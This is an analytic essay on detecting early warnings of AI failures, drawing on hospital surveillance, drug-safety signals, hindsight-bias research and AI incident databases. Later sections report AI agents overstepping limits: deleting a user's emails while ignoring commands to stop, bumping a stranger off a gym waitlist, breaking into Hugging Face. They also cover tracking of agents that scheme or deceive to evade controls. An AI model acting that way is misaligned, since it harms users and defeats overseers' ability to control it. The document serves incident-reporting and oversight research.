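Imperial College has run a related system for English hospitals since 2007. It covers 122 diagnoses and procedures, and sets each alarm limit so that chance alone has a 0.1% probability of triggering an alarm in a year. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* reports that the system played a critical role in triggering the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, where inquiries later found severe failings in emergency care. This is one success among the many alarms the system has raised.

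Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, counted 860 alarms between April 2007 and October 2016, or about 90 a year. Even if all 154 of these hospital organisations in England had treated all 122 groups of patients, chance would have produced only about 19 alarms a year. Most of the alarms must therefore have had another cause, though not necessarily bad care. For example, if a hospital records its patients' other illnesses carelessly, they look healthier than they are, so its death rate looks too high.

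The Care Quality Commission, which regulates English hospitals, pursued 154 alarms from 2011 to 2013. Hospitals reported care they could improve in 69% of these cases, and failings that might have affected patients in 25%. Cecil and colleagues caution that hospitals may have found problems because the alarm led them to look, and that nobody searched hospitals without an alarm in the same way. An earlier study had found avoidable deaths at every hospital it sampled, so the 69% figure is weak evidence that the alarms picked out the right hospitals.

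Hospitals typically received a letter 15 weeks after the score crossed the limit, and investigations that reviewed patients' notes then took a median of about a year. Deaths continued during this time, so counting every death after the alarm date as preventable is too optimistic.

*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* did compare alarms with a separate assessment of each hospital. It reran the sequential test on 23,020 heart operations in Massachusetts, using the same error rates and doubled odds as in the example above. Across 83 hospital-years, the test raised six alarms, while the state's public reports had identified five cases of unusually high mortality. Because both methods used deaths within 30 days of surgery, the similar counts show that the faster method can roughly reproduce the official results, but not whether either method identifies bad surgery.

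### Signals in reports of side effects

Reports of drug side effects resemble AI incident reports more closely than hospital records do. Doctors, patients and companies report to regulators when they suspect a drug has harmed someone, and many cases go unreported. Regulators search these reports for combinations of a drug and a reaction that appear more often than expected.

One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. If 5% of reports about a drug mention liver failure, and 1% of reports about other drugs do, the ratio is 5. The calculation doesn't require knowing how many people take each drug, which would make it attractive for AI incidents. But a lawsuit or news story about one reaction can prompt many reports and raise the ratio even if the drug is no more dangerous than before.

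The European Medicines Agency (EMA) tested this measure retrospectively. In EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), Yolanda Alvarez and colleagues took 405 important reactions that had been added to official drug information between September 2003 and March 2007. They counted a signal when a drug and reaction had at least three reports and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio lay entirely above 1. They then checked whether the signal had come before existing methods raised the problem:

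| Timing of the signal | Reactions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier than existing methods | 217 | 54% |
| Later than existing methods | 79 | 20% |
| No signal during the study | 109 | 27% |

The early signals came an average of 2.45 years sooner. But the same rule produced 1,561 signals that staff would have had to assess, or about seven for each problem caught early. By this measure the predictive value was about 14%. That is probably an underestimate, because some of the other signals may have reflected real reactions that regulators had not yet recognised.

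Seven assessments for each early detection is a much better ratio than the one for murderous GPs, and an assessor can dismiss a weak drug signal without putting anyone under suspicion. EMA still recommended the method only as an addition to existing ones, because it had missed or been slower to find almost half of the reactions. The study also measured how quickly regulators could have noticed a problem, not how quickly they would have been confident enough to warn doctors.

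### Reactions with dates, and drugs that did not cause them

Researchers can test signals more rigorously with a reference set. This lists drug reactions accepted as real, along with negative controls, which are pairs of drugs and reactions that seem unrelated. Older sets relied on well-known reactions, which made the test too easy because doctors report a reaction more often once they have heard of it.

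Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014), in *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, built a set of adverse drug reactions from warnings that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added to drug labels in 2013. They started with 975 label changes and discarded those that would have made the test unfair, such as reactions that appeared on an earlier label or that researchers had seen in trials before the drug went on sale. After merging duplicates and grouping related symptoms, they had 62 reactions.

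The negative controls were 75 random pairings of the same drugs and reactions, kept only if the drug's label did not list the reaction. Each drug and each reaction appeared about equally often in both groups. A widely used drug therefore could not make the signals look accurate just by attracting many reports, because it also appeared in the controls.

They then ran the FDA's own signal method on only the reports available by the end of a given year. They measured accuracy as the probability that a real reaction scores higher than a negative control, where 50% is no better than guessing. Accuracy was 81% with reports up to late 2013, 77% with reports up to the end of 2011, and 70% with reports up to the end of 2007.

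In 2007 the real reactions already had a median of 11 reports each and the negative controls had a median of nine, so the number of reports barely distinguished them. Someone looking back at the real reactions from 2013 could still have said that the reports were there all along. What accuracy there was came from comparing each number of reports with the number expected by chance.

Harpaz and colleagues also searched the medical literature. By the end of 2009, at least three years before the official warnings, one or more published articles had linked the drug to the reaction for 27 of the 62 real reactions and 5 of the 75 controls. The sensitivity was 44%, the false-positive rate 7% and the likelihood ratio about 6.5. The set gives no base rate, but if only 1 in 100 untested drug-reaction pairs were real, about 6% of the pairs with an article would be real.

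FDA staff can begin investigating a reaction up to two years before the label changes, so a signal that appeared a year before the warning may not have been new to them. The negative controls are also uncertain, because a reaction missing from the label may be one that nobody has discovered yet. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* is stricter and accepts a reaction as a negative control only if no drug in the same class lists it.

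### A reference set for AI failures

A similar set for AI would pair each system with a kind of failure it had suffered. Suppose one company's customer-service agent paid out millions in mistaken refunds, and another company's agent leaked customers' data. The negative controls could pair the first agent with a data leak and the second with costly mistaken refunds, provided that each agent could have caused the other's failure but had not. Each company would then appear among both the failures and the controls, which would reduce the influence of its size and fame.

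The set would need the date of each failure, the publication date of each earlier report and, where possible, the date the developer learned of the problem. It would also need copies of the reports as they stood at the cut-off date, because editors of databases and news sites revise them later. For each control, it would need to show how long the system had been in use and how much people had used it. AI incident databases mostly don't record this information.

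This is easier for drugs, because the active ingredient of a pill stays the same for years. Harpaz and colleagues could treat different brands of one drug as a single drug. An AI product can keep its name while the developer replaces the model behind it, and several products can use the same model under different names. The set would have to record the model, its tools and its instructions at each date. Following the stricter rule for drugs, it should also exclude controls that use the same model as a system that failed, since they may share an undiscovered fault.

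The evidence that a failure occurred should come from a different source from the warnings being tested. Harpaz and colleagues did not use medical articles to confirm the drug reactions they studied, because they wanted to test whether such articles gave early warning. The AI Incident Database relies mainly on the press, so using it to select failures and then searching the press for warnings would favour systems that journalists already followed closely. Recalls, court findings and mandatory company reports would be better sources for the failures.

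Such a set would probably be small. About 6% of the label changes that Harpaz and colleagues started with produced a usable reaction. If the same share of the 815 incidents in Russo and colleagues' data were usable, about 50 failures would remain. They would be spread over self-driving cars, chatbots, face recognition and many other uses, leaving a handful of each kind to test.

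## How knowing the outcome changes judgement

Even with a good reference set, someone would have to decide which of the old reports counted as warnings, and knowing which systems failed may change how they read a report. Psychologists distinguish hindsight bias, which makes an event seem more predictable once it has happened, from outcome bias, which makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly, even to someone who knows what the odds were.

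### Probabilities assigned after the event

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the best-known experiments on hindsight bias with students in Israel. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes three of them. In the first, students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. One group did not learn the outcome. Four other groups read an extra sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, with a different outcome for each group.

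| Outcome of the war | Average probability, students told nothing | Average probability, students told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Only one of these outcomes was true, so most of the students who raised their estimates did so for something that never happened. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four different events, and in every one students gave the reported outcome a higher probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. On average, the report roughly doubled the odds that students gave to an outcome, which is the change that evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 should produce.

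In the second experiment, Fischhoff told students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The average increase was still 9.2 points. In the third, he asked students to guess what others who didn't know the outcome had answered, and the increase was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8.

Fischhoff also had students rate how relevant each fact in the account was to the outcome, on a seven-point scale. Students told of a British victory gave the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" an average of 5.8, while those told of a Gurkha victory gave it 4.1. People who code incident reports do something similar when they decide which details matter.

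Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's online replication record, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success, with 890 participants in 2021, and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. These three replications are a small part of the evidence on hindsight bias, and the wider literature gives a better idea of how large the bias is.

### Judging a decision by its result

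*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested whether a bad result lowers people's opinion of a decision even when they know the probabilities. Twenty American undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to perform a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

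Across all matched cases, success raised the average rating by 0.70 points. Students gave the successful version a higher rating in 44% of pairs and a lower one in 9%. They gave both versions the same rating in 46%, often because they remembered their earlier answer.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, removed this problem by showing each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. The effect was larger, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. It was 0.64 standard deviations even among people who said outcomes should not affect the rating.

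Knowing the outcome also affects experts' judgement. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases of patient injury related to anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They then asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed to permanent and rose by 28 points when it was changed to temporary.

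The anaesthetists used their own idea of reasonable practice, without a written standard. A coder deciding whether an earlier AI incident was "serious" is in much the same position, and may rate it higher if they know that someone later died.

### A flood before and after it happened

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied a decision about whether to take a precaution. Their 76 participants, all Stanford undergraduates, heard testimony about a city that had built a drawbridge over a river. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ someone to raise the bridge in winter if ice or debris threatened to block the water. A flood would cost $1 million, so the precaution was worthwhile if the annual chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. Participants were given this threshold in their instructions.

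One group heard the testimony at a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to hire the operator, and only 24% of them chose to hire. The others heard nearly the same testimony at a trial, after the city had declined to hire anyone and a barge had jammed under the bridge and caused a flood. In this group, 57% found the city liable, although the judge had told them to use only the information available when the city decided.

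The first group may have been wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people may underestimate dangers that haven't yet materialised, which they call a foresight bias. The testimony doesn't show whether the first group was wrong. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, and had never risen as high as the new bridge. But the bridge created a new way for the river to flood, which could not appear in those 60 years of records. The experiment does show that knowing about the flood moved many people across a fixed threshold.

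The setting may explain part of the difference, since a trial encourages people to look for someone to blame. The Jury Expert describes a similar gap in a 1999 study by Reid Hastie and colleagues. In that study, 33% of participants thought beforehand that a railway should stay closed, while 67% found the company negligent after a train crashed and spilled toxic material.

### How large the effect is

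Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 results from 95 studies and found that hindsight bias had an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If the estimates follow a bell curve, a random person who knows the outcome would rate it as more likely than a random person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

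In *The hindsight bias*, an earlier review of 122 studies, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) found a correlation of 0.17 and called the effect small. They calculated that the bias might change the decisions of 0% to 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what kind of outcome people learned about. Both reviews found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for other material, so the average may overstate the bias in reading about real events.

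Even a small bias can make unrelated reports look like warning signs. Suppose a company's earlier reports are unrelated to whether its refund agent fails. In both the failure and control groups, 10% of companies have a report that clearly meets the written rule, and another 30% have a borderline one, such as a customer complaint that the company disputes. Raters who don't know the outcomes accept a third of the borderline reports, so they find the sign in 20% of each group and the likelihood ratio is 1. If knowing about a failure leads them to accept two-thirds of the borderline reports in the failure group, they find the sign in 30% of failures but still 20% of controls, and the ratio rises to 1.5.

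With these proportions, biased coding could not produce the ratio of 8 in the refund example. Even if raters accepted every borderline report about a failure and none about a control, the ratio would be 4. So biased coding is a serious problem for weak signs but less so for strong ones, as long as the written rule limits how many cases are open to judgement.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

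*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) divides the bias into three levels. People may misremember what they predicted ("I said it would happen"), believe the outcome was inevitable ("It had to happen"), or believe they could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). Roese and Vohs consider these levels only partly separate and describe the evidence for the division as sparse, but the division is useful for working out where incident reports can go wrong.

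Misremembering affects the people interviewed for a report more than those who code it, because coders made no predictions to misremember. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, when the same people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. After an AI failure, an engineer may be making the same honest mistake when telling a journalist that everyone had expected it.

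Believing that an outcome was inevitable distorts how coders classify causes. A coder who knows about the Arizona death may see the running of a red light in San Francisco as an early step towards it, and give both the same cause without checking whether they involved the same fault. Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias is stronger when events make a better story, and these two incidents are easy to link into one.

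Believing that an outcome was foreseeable biases coders most when a form asks whether a report "should have alerted" the developer. Coders who know the outcome can't easily answer that, as Fischhoff's second and third experiments showed. They can more reliably judge whether the report describes a mistaken refund by the agent. Researchers can then test statistically whether such reports were useful warnings.

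### Warnings and alternative explanations

The simplest remedy is to tell raters about the bias and ask them to resist it. Kamin and Rachlinski's review of earlier experiments found that this did not work, and neither did urging people to try harder or paying them for unbiased answers.

In their own experiment, the judge warned one of the two trial groups about hindsight and asked them to think of ways the flood might not have happened. In this group 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% of the group that heard no such warning. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed the effect of an instruction that removed half of the bias. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) is more optimistic about instructing jurors and describes a pre-jury instruction as promising.

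Asking people to explain how a different outcome could have happened has worked better, if they have to do it explicitly. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that participants in the successful studies had to state reasons for another outcome or list facts supporting each possible one, while their own participants only had to think about it. Even the successful versions reduced the bias without removing it. Guilbault and colleagues found that effects were no smaller on average in studies that tried to reduce the bias, but that average combines many kinds of remedy, so one of them could still work.

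Before rating each incident, raters could write down the most likely way it could have ended harmlessly. For a disputed refund, they might write that the company corrected the error and nothing more happened. They would have to do this for controls too, or the exercise would change the ratings of only one group. It would add a lot of work to a large study, and the benefit is uncertain.

### Hiding the outcome

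Raters who never learn the outcome can't be biased by it. In these experiments, the people who didn't know the outcome were in effect blinded raters, and their answers differed from those of people who knew it and tried to ignore it. Blinding is therefore the best-supported remedy, but it is hard to do with incident reports.

Courts face the same difficulty. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors decide whether a defendant was negligent before learning what happened. They note that jurors would probably still guess there had been an accident, because otherwise there would be no trial. Raters may also recognise a famous case even when the names are removed. For example, almost any engineer who read about cold rubber seals on a rocket booster would think of Challenger.

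Removing names also doesn't correct the bias in a report whose author already knew the outcome. A lawsuit over a death may quote months of earlier conversations with a chatbot, but lawyers chose those quotations after the death. A rater who doesn't know the outcome still sees a selection that makes it look obvious. The remedy is to go back to material that existed before the failure and sample it the same way for cases and controls, for example by taking 50 random conversations from each user.

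All nine news reports about the Uber red-light incident appeared before the Arizona death, so knowledge of the death can't have influenced them. The AI Incident Database's page links the two events, so raters should see the original articles instead.

An investigator who cannot blind raters to the outcome can still measure the bias by copying the design that Caplan and colleagues used. Raters would read the same report with a randomly assigned ending, in which the company either suffered a large loss or had no further trouble. If they find a warning in 40% of reports with the bad ending and 30% of the same reports with the good one, the ending accounts for the 10-percentage-point difference. The investigator should tell raters afterwards that some of the endings were false.

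### Language models as raters

A language model can code thousands of reports for warning signs without fatigue or contact with other raters. But if its training data include news from after the failure, the outcome may influence its ratings. Removing the company's name may not prevent this if the model can identify the case from the remaining details.

People who test language models as forecasters have the same problem. They often ask a model to "predict" events that have already happened, because waiting for new events is slow. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Daniel Paleka and colleagues warn that information from after the supposed forecast date can enter such tests in several ways. A model's stated training cut-off does not reliably indicate how recent its training data is. If the model can search the web, date-filtered results may include pages edited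 after the forecast date, and the search engine may rank old pages using information from after the event.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose someone in 2026 builds a test only from questions whose answers are already known, and includes "Will this company's agent lose $1 million by 2030?" The answer must be yes, because nobody could know before 2030 that it was no. A model could exploit this form of selection on the outcome without knowing anything about the company.

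Telling a model to ignore what it knows seems to work about as badly as it did with Fischhoff's students. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared models told to disregard everything after a certain date with models that lacked the later information, and found a large gap between them. Reading the models' written reasoning did not solve the problem, because the later information could affect an answer even when the reasoning never mentioned it.

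A model avoids the most direct leak of the outcome if all its training, including fine-tuning, ended before the failure and it has no access to the live web. Such a model may be available for recent failures, but it is not a practical option for the Arizona death in March 2018, because language models of that time were far too weak to code news reports reliably.

A model whose training data ends before a failure can still learn the outcome from the material it reads. For example, a model trained in 2024 will learn about a 2025 death from a lawsuit filed afterwards. The instructions can also reveal the outcome if the investigator asks about "missed warnings" for the failures and "complaints" for the controls. Even with an early training cut-off, the model may be a poor rater. It may rate large companies' mistakes as more alarming than small companies' mistakes, as the press tends to.

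Before coding starts, the investigator can check whether the model recognises a case by removing the names from the report and asking the model to identify the company and say what happened next. Another rater should code the cases it recognises. The investigator can also swap the names of companies that failed with those of companies that didn't, leaving the events unchanged. If the ratings follow the names, the model is using information from outside the report. A model that passes both checks may still be influenced by the outcome, since it may have learned a vague association between a type of product and failure.

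### When hindsight is fair

A company criticised after a disaster has an incentive to attribute the criticism to hindsight bias. But if every criticism made after a failure were suspect, nobody could establish negligence, because people rarely investigate decisions that turned out well.

Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome is a reason to suspect a bad decision when outsiders know little about what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead them. They give space-shuttle accidents as an example. The suspicion should lead to an investigation, and it should carry less weight as the investigators learn what the decision-maker knew.

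Roese and Vohs add that knowledge gained from a failure is appropriate for planning what to do next. It leads to error when people use it to judge what someone should have known earlier. After the flood in Kamin and Rachlinski's story, the city could sensibly hire an operator for the next winter without admitting negligence the winter before.

When a company says its critics are judging with hindsight, the best answer is a dated record from before the failure that shows what the company knew, how likely it thought the failure was, which precautions it considered and why it rejected them. The FAA's risk estimate for the 737 MAX comes close, because FAA staff made it before the second crash, so that crash can't have influenced it. Critics can dispute whether the FAA was right to let the aircraft fly, but hindsight doesn't explain why the risk looked high. Records can also limit how much a sympathetic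 account can excuse, as the flight data on cold and O-ring damage do for Vaughan's account of Challenger.

A single alarming memo is weaker evidence, because investigators may have found it only by searching for something that fitted the disaster. The memo can still support a finding of negligence if it identified the fault, proposed a cheap remedy and reached someone with the authority to act.

Recorded probabilities are even more useful when a company makes many similar decisions. Suppose it estimates a 1% chance of serious failure before each of 200 launches, and 10 of the launches fail. If the estimates were right and the launches independent, the chance of 10 or more failures would be less than 1 in 20,000. The company could blame bad luck for any one failure, but not for all 10. It could avoid this scrutiny by never writing its estimates down, so the method depends on someone requiring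 the records before anything goes wrong.

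## What AI incident databases record and leave out

Outsiders rarely see the estimates a company made before a failure, so they usually have to look for warning signs in public collections of AI incidents. Editors or software assemble these collections from news stories and social media posts. A system missing from them may have worked well, or nobody may have written about its failures.

### Five public collections

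| Collection | What enters | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm, mostly from press reports | Human editors |
| AIAAIC repository | Public events that caused or could have caused harm | Editors, who also take submissions |
| OECD monitor | News about AI harms and hazards | Mostly software |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Incidents from the AI Incident Database | Language models classify them |
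| Loss of Control Observatory | Posts on X that show AI systems deceiving people or defying instructions | Language models score them |

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) definition quoted by Sidhu and colleagues requires an incident to have become public. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with UK government funding. The MIT tracker adds labels but no new events, so an incident that appears in both the tracker and the AI Incident Database has only one source.

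Chincholikar and Chawla's *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (2026) counted 1,597 incidents in the AI Incident Database on 27 July 2026. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* reported that the OECD monitor was adding about 330 reports a month in 2025. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reported that the Observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 by August.

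These totals count different things. The OECD monitor's software classified job cuts at Barclays as an AI incident because a news story attributed them to the bank's use of AI. It also created a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), from press coverage of the Observatory's statistics, although the coverage concerned more than 300 separate incidents. Human editors, too, must decide what to count as one incident. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. An editor could record this as one incident or as one for every family.

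The databases also differ in how soon they record an event. The Observatory's method could in principle detect a post within minutes. The OECD monitor depends on how quickly the press reports an event, and the MIT tracker depends on when the AI Incident Database adds it. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. Of the first 122, only 41 are dated within those three months, and 47 are dated 2025 or earlier.

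Editors' choices also affect the totals. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and worked backwards through the local press to find more. Of the 25 new incidents he grouped as political influence operations, 14 concerned Kosovo. This group made up 17% of the batch, but would have made up only 8% without the Kosovo incidents. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

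Changes in each label's share of incidents need similar caution. According to MIT, the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while incidents involving generated images, voices and video grew to about half of the total. A large enough increase in deepfake scams would lower the share of capability and robustness failures even if the number of those failures kept rising.

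### How one event reached the records

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, gave her email access to an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. The agent began removing her emails and ignored repeated commands to stop. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) found 112 posts on X about the event over 17 days, which the Observatory counted as one incident.

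The AI Incident Database lists it as Incident 1542, dated 23 February. If its editors number incidents in the order they add them, they added this one after 4 June, more than three months later. The two records also differ on what happened. According to the Observatory's summary, the agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails, but according to the database's title, it reportedly tried to delete them.

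An event appears in either collection only if someone noticed it, recognised it as a safety problem and published a report of it, and an editor or software then accepted the report.

Yue noticed the problem while the agent was still running, but many users would not have. In another of the Observatory's cases, an OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to give its user the place, apparently without the user's knowledge. The stranger probably could not have guessed why they were removed. Companies with automated monitoring also miss problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents.

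Yue's job also made her likely to recognise the event as a safety problem. Someone else might have blamed a bug or their own instructions. The Observatory therefore probably misses much of what happens to less technical users. Software developers posted most of the cases it recorded in 2026.

Many developers cannot publish what they see because their employers require confidentiality. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, points out that a company's written record of harms may be subject to legal discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents. This gives the companies that best understand their failures a strong reason not to write them down.

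AI incident databases reject or overlook most of what people publish about incidents. The Observatory collects only posts with an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation, so it usually misses accurate descriptions in plain text. The AI Incident Database relies mainly on journalists, who are more likely to cover a death than an agent that evaded a restriction on deleting files. The database's batch for May to July included only 11 incidents under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. The Observatory, which accepts much less serious events, recorded more than 300 incidents in July alone.

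Near misses are the most likely to go unrecorded, because there is no harm to complain or sue about. Mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does so for AI.

A small disadvantage for near misses at each stage becomes a large one over all four. Suppose a harmful event has a 50% chance of getting through each stage, and a near miss has a 20% chance. About 6% of harmful events would reach a database, but only 0.16% of near misses. If 100 serious failures had each followed one near miss, a tester would probably find none of those near misses in the database and could wrongly conclude that there had been no warning.

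### What companies tell their investors

The securities filings of companies listed in the US are another possible source of reports. These companies have to tell investors about material events, roughly those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Chincholikar and Chawla checked how many incidents in the AI Incident Database later appeared in these filings.

The researchers started with 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 and matched 307 of them to 21 listed US companies. In most of the others, the organisation was not identifiable, could not be matched with confidence, or was a private company such as OpenAI. Alphabet and Meta accounted for more than half of the 307. The researchers then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after the incident.

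| Closest match in the filings | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| Only a related legal consequence | 3 |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Only seven incidents, or 2.3%, were identifiable in the filings. A second coder disagreed with all three classifications in the "legal consequence" row, and the total could be as low as five, depending on how those disagreements are resolved. The search seems to have worked well, since the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the other incidents in full and found no disclosure they had missed.

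The disclosed incidents tended to involve large sums or legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported about $304 million in charges for winding down a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment connected with its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise. None of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors was disclosed.

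These results show that securities filings would be a poor place to look for warnings. They don't show that companies broke the law, since many of the incidents may have been too small to matter to investors. General statements about AI risk would be little better as warnings, since only 84 of the 278 matched both the technology and the harm involved in the incident. The researchers didn't check whether companies had written this language before the incident, or how often companies without incidents use it. If nearly every technology company warns of AI risks every year, those warnings can't help predict which one will have a failure.

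The study also cannot show how many incidents are missing from both records, because it began with those in the AI Incident Database. In principle, a tester could estimate the total from two separately compiled lists, as ecologists estimate animal populations from two catches. If one list has 100 incidents, another has 200 and 20 appear on both, the estimated total is 100 × 200 / 20, or 1,000. But this method assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Famous incidents, such as the deletion of Yue's emails, tend to appear on both, which makes the estimate too low.

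### Whether loss of control is becoming more common

The Observatory's rising totals are harder to interpret than they look. It searches for scheming, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that differ from those of its users or developers. It also counts related behaviour that has only one of these features, such as openly ignoring an instruction. From 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, it reduced 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents:

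| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts matching the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts passing a quick check by a language model | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring at least 5 out of 9 from a stronger model | 895 |
| Incidents left after merging duplicates | 698 |

The stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, did about as well as the two human reviewers on 52 test posts. Its weighted Cohen's kappa with their consensus was 0.77, compared with 0.70 between the reviewers. But 516 of the 698 incidents had the minimum score of 5, which is for cases where the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the report's credibility is in some doubt. Some of these were probably ordinary mistakes.

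Merging duplicates also caused errors. The software at first combined six unrelated cases of Claude deleting users' data into one, and a later review corrected this. The error mattered because someone looking for precursors wants to find repeated failures of one product. The same review split five posts about Replit, a coding tool, into five incidents, although the paper describes two of the posts as later reports of events already on the list. One of those events appears to be a database deletion that *Fortune* reported in July 2025, before the study period began.

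Despite these problems, the increase was too large to be due to chance. The Observatory found 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. Part of the rise came from more posting. The number of posts that passed the quick check rose 1.7-fold. If incidents had risen at the same rate, there would have been about 112 in the last 32 days, and the actual number was 2.9 times that.

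Heavier use of AI agents could explain much of the rest. Several new agents and coding models came out during the study, including OpenClaw in November. Nobody knows how many tasks people gave agents each month, so nobody can calculate incidents per task. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they lack these task counts and cannot separate heavier use from a change in the agents' behaviour.

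Attention could also have increased the share of users who posted good evidence. Yue's experience went viral during the last 32 days, and her story may have prompted others to share screenshots they would otherwise have kept private. If agent use had risen by 45% and users had become twice as likely to post evidence, these two changes would account for the remaining 2.9-fold increase. Comparing incidents in the weeks before and after Yue's post would help test whether it led more users to post evidence.

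Later figures make a steady rise in dangerous behaviour less likely. Shaffer Shane and colleagues estimated that incidents had grown by about 47% a month, a rate that would have led to about 1,900 in July 2026. The Observatory reported more than 300 that month, close to the figure for February and March. July's total was nearly twice June's, so if the Observatory hadn't changed its method, incidents must have fallen by about half between early March and June.

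The Observatory also says that more severe incidents make up a growing share of the total. That is better evidence of a change in behaviour than the totals, because heavier use alone would produce more incidents of every severity. But users may also have given agents more access to files and accounts, so the same mistake would do more damage.

### Which incidents companies have to report

Mandatory reports could avoid some of these problems because they would not depend on an event becoming famous. But the main laws cover mostly serious harm. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Reports are due within two days for infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death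 and 15 days for the rest.

California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. It requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or from their alteration or theft
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- death or injury caused by loss of control of a model
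- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce it

Developers normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

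Only the last of California's four categories can apply before anyone is harmed. It requires deception aimed at the developer, so an agent that lies to its user doesn't qualify. The deletion of Yue's emails would almost certainly fall outside both laws.

Even a much more serious event can fall below the threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California officials said the break-in did not have to be reported, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

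Reports under these laws may still become a good record of failures, but they would be a poor record of precursors, because most precursors are less harmful than the failures that follow. The nuclear industry's precursor programme worked because plants had to report faulty equipment even when nobody was hurt.

### Proposals to collect more

GovAI recommends that lawmakers require developers to report near misses, as well as incidents that occur during training, testing and internal use. It also wants lawmakers to specify which data developers must keep, require independent investigations of the most serious events, and try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) likewise defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm.

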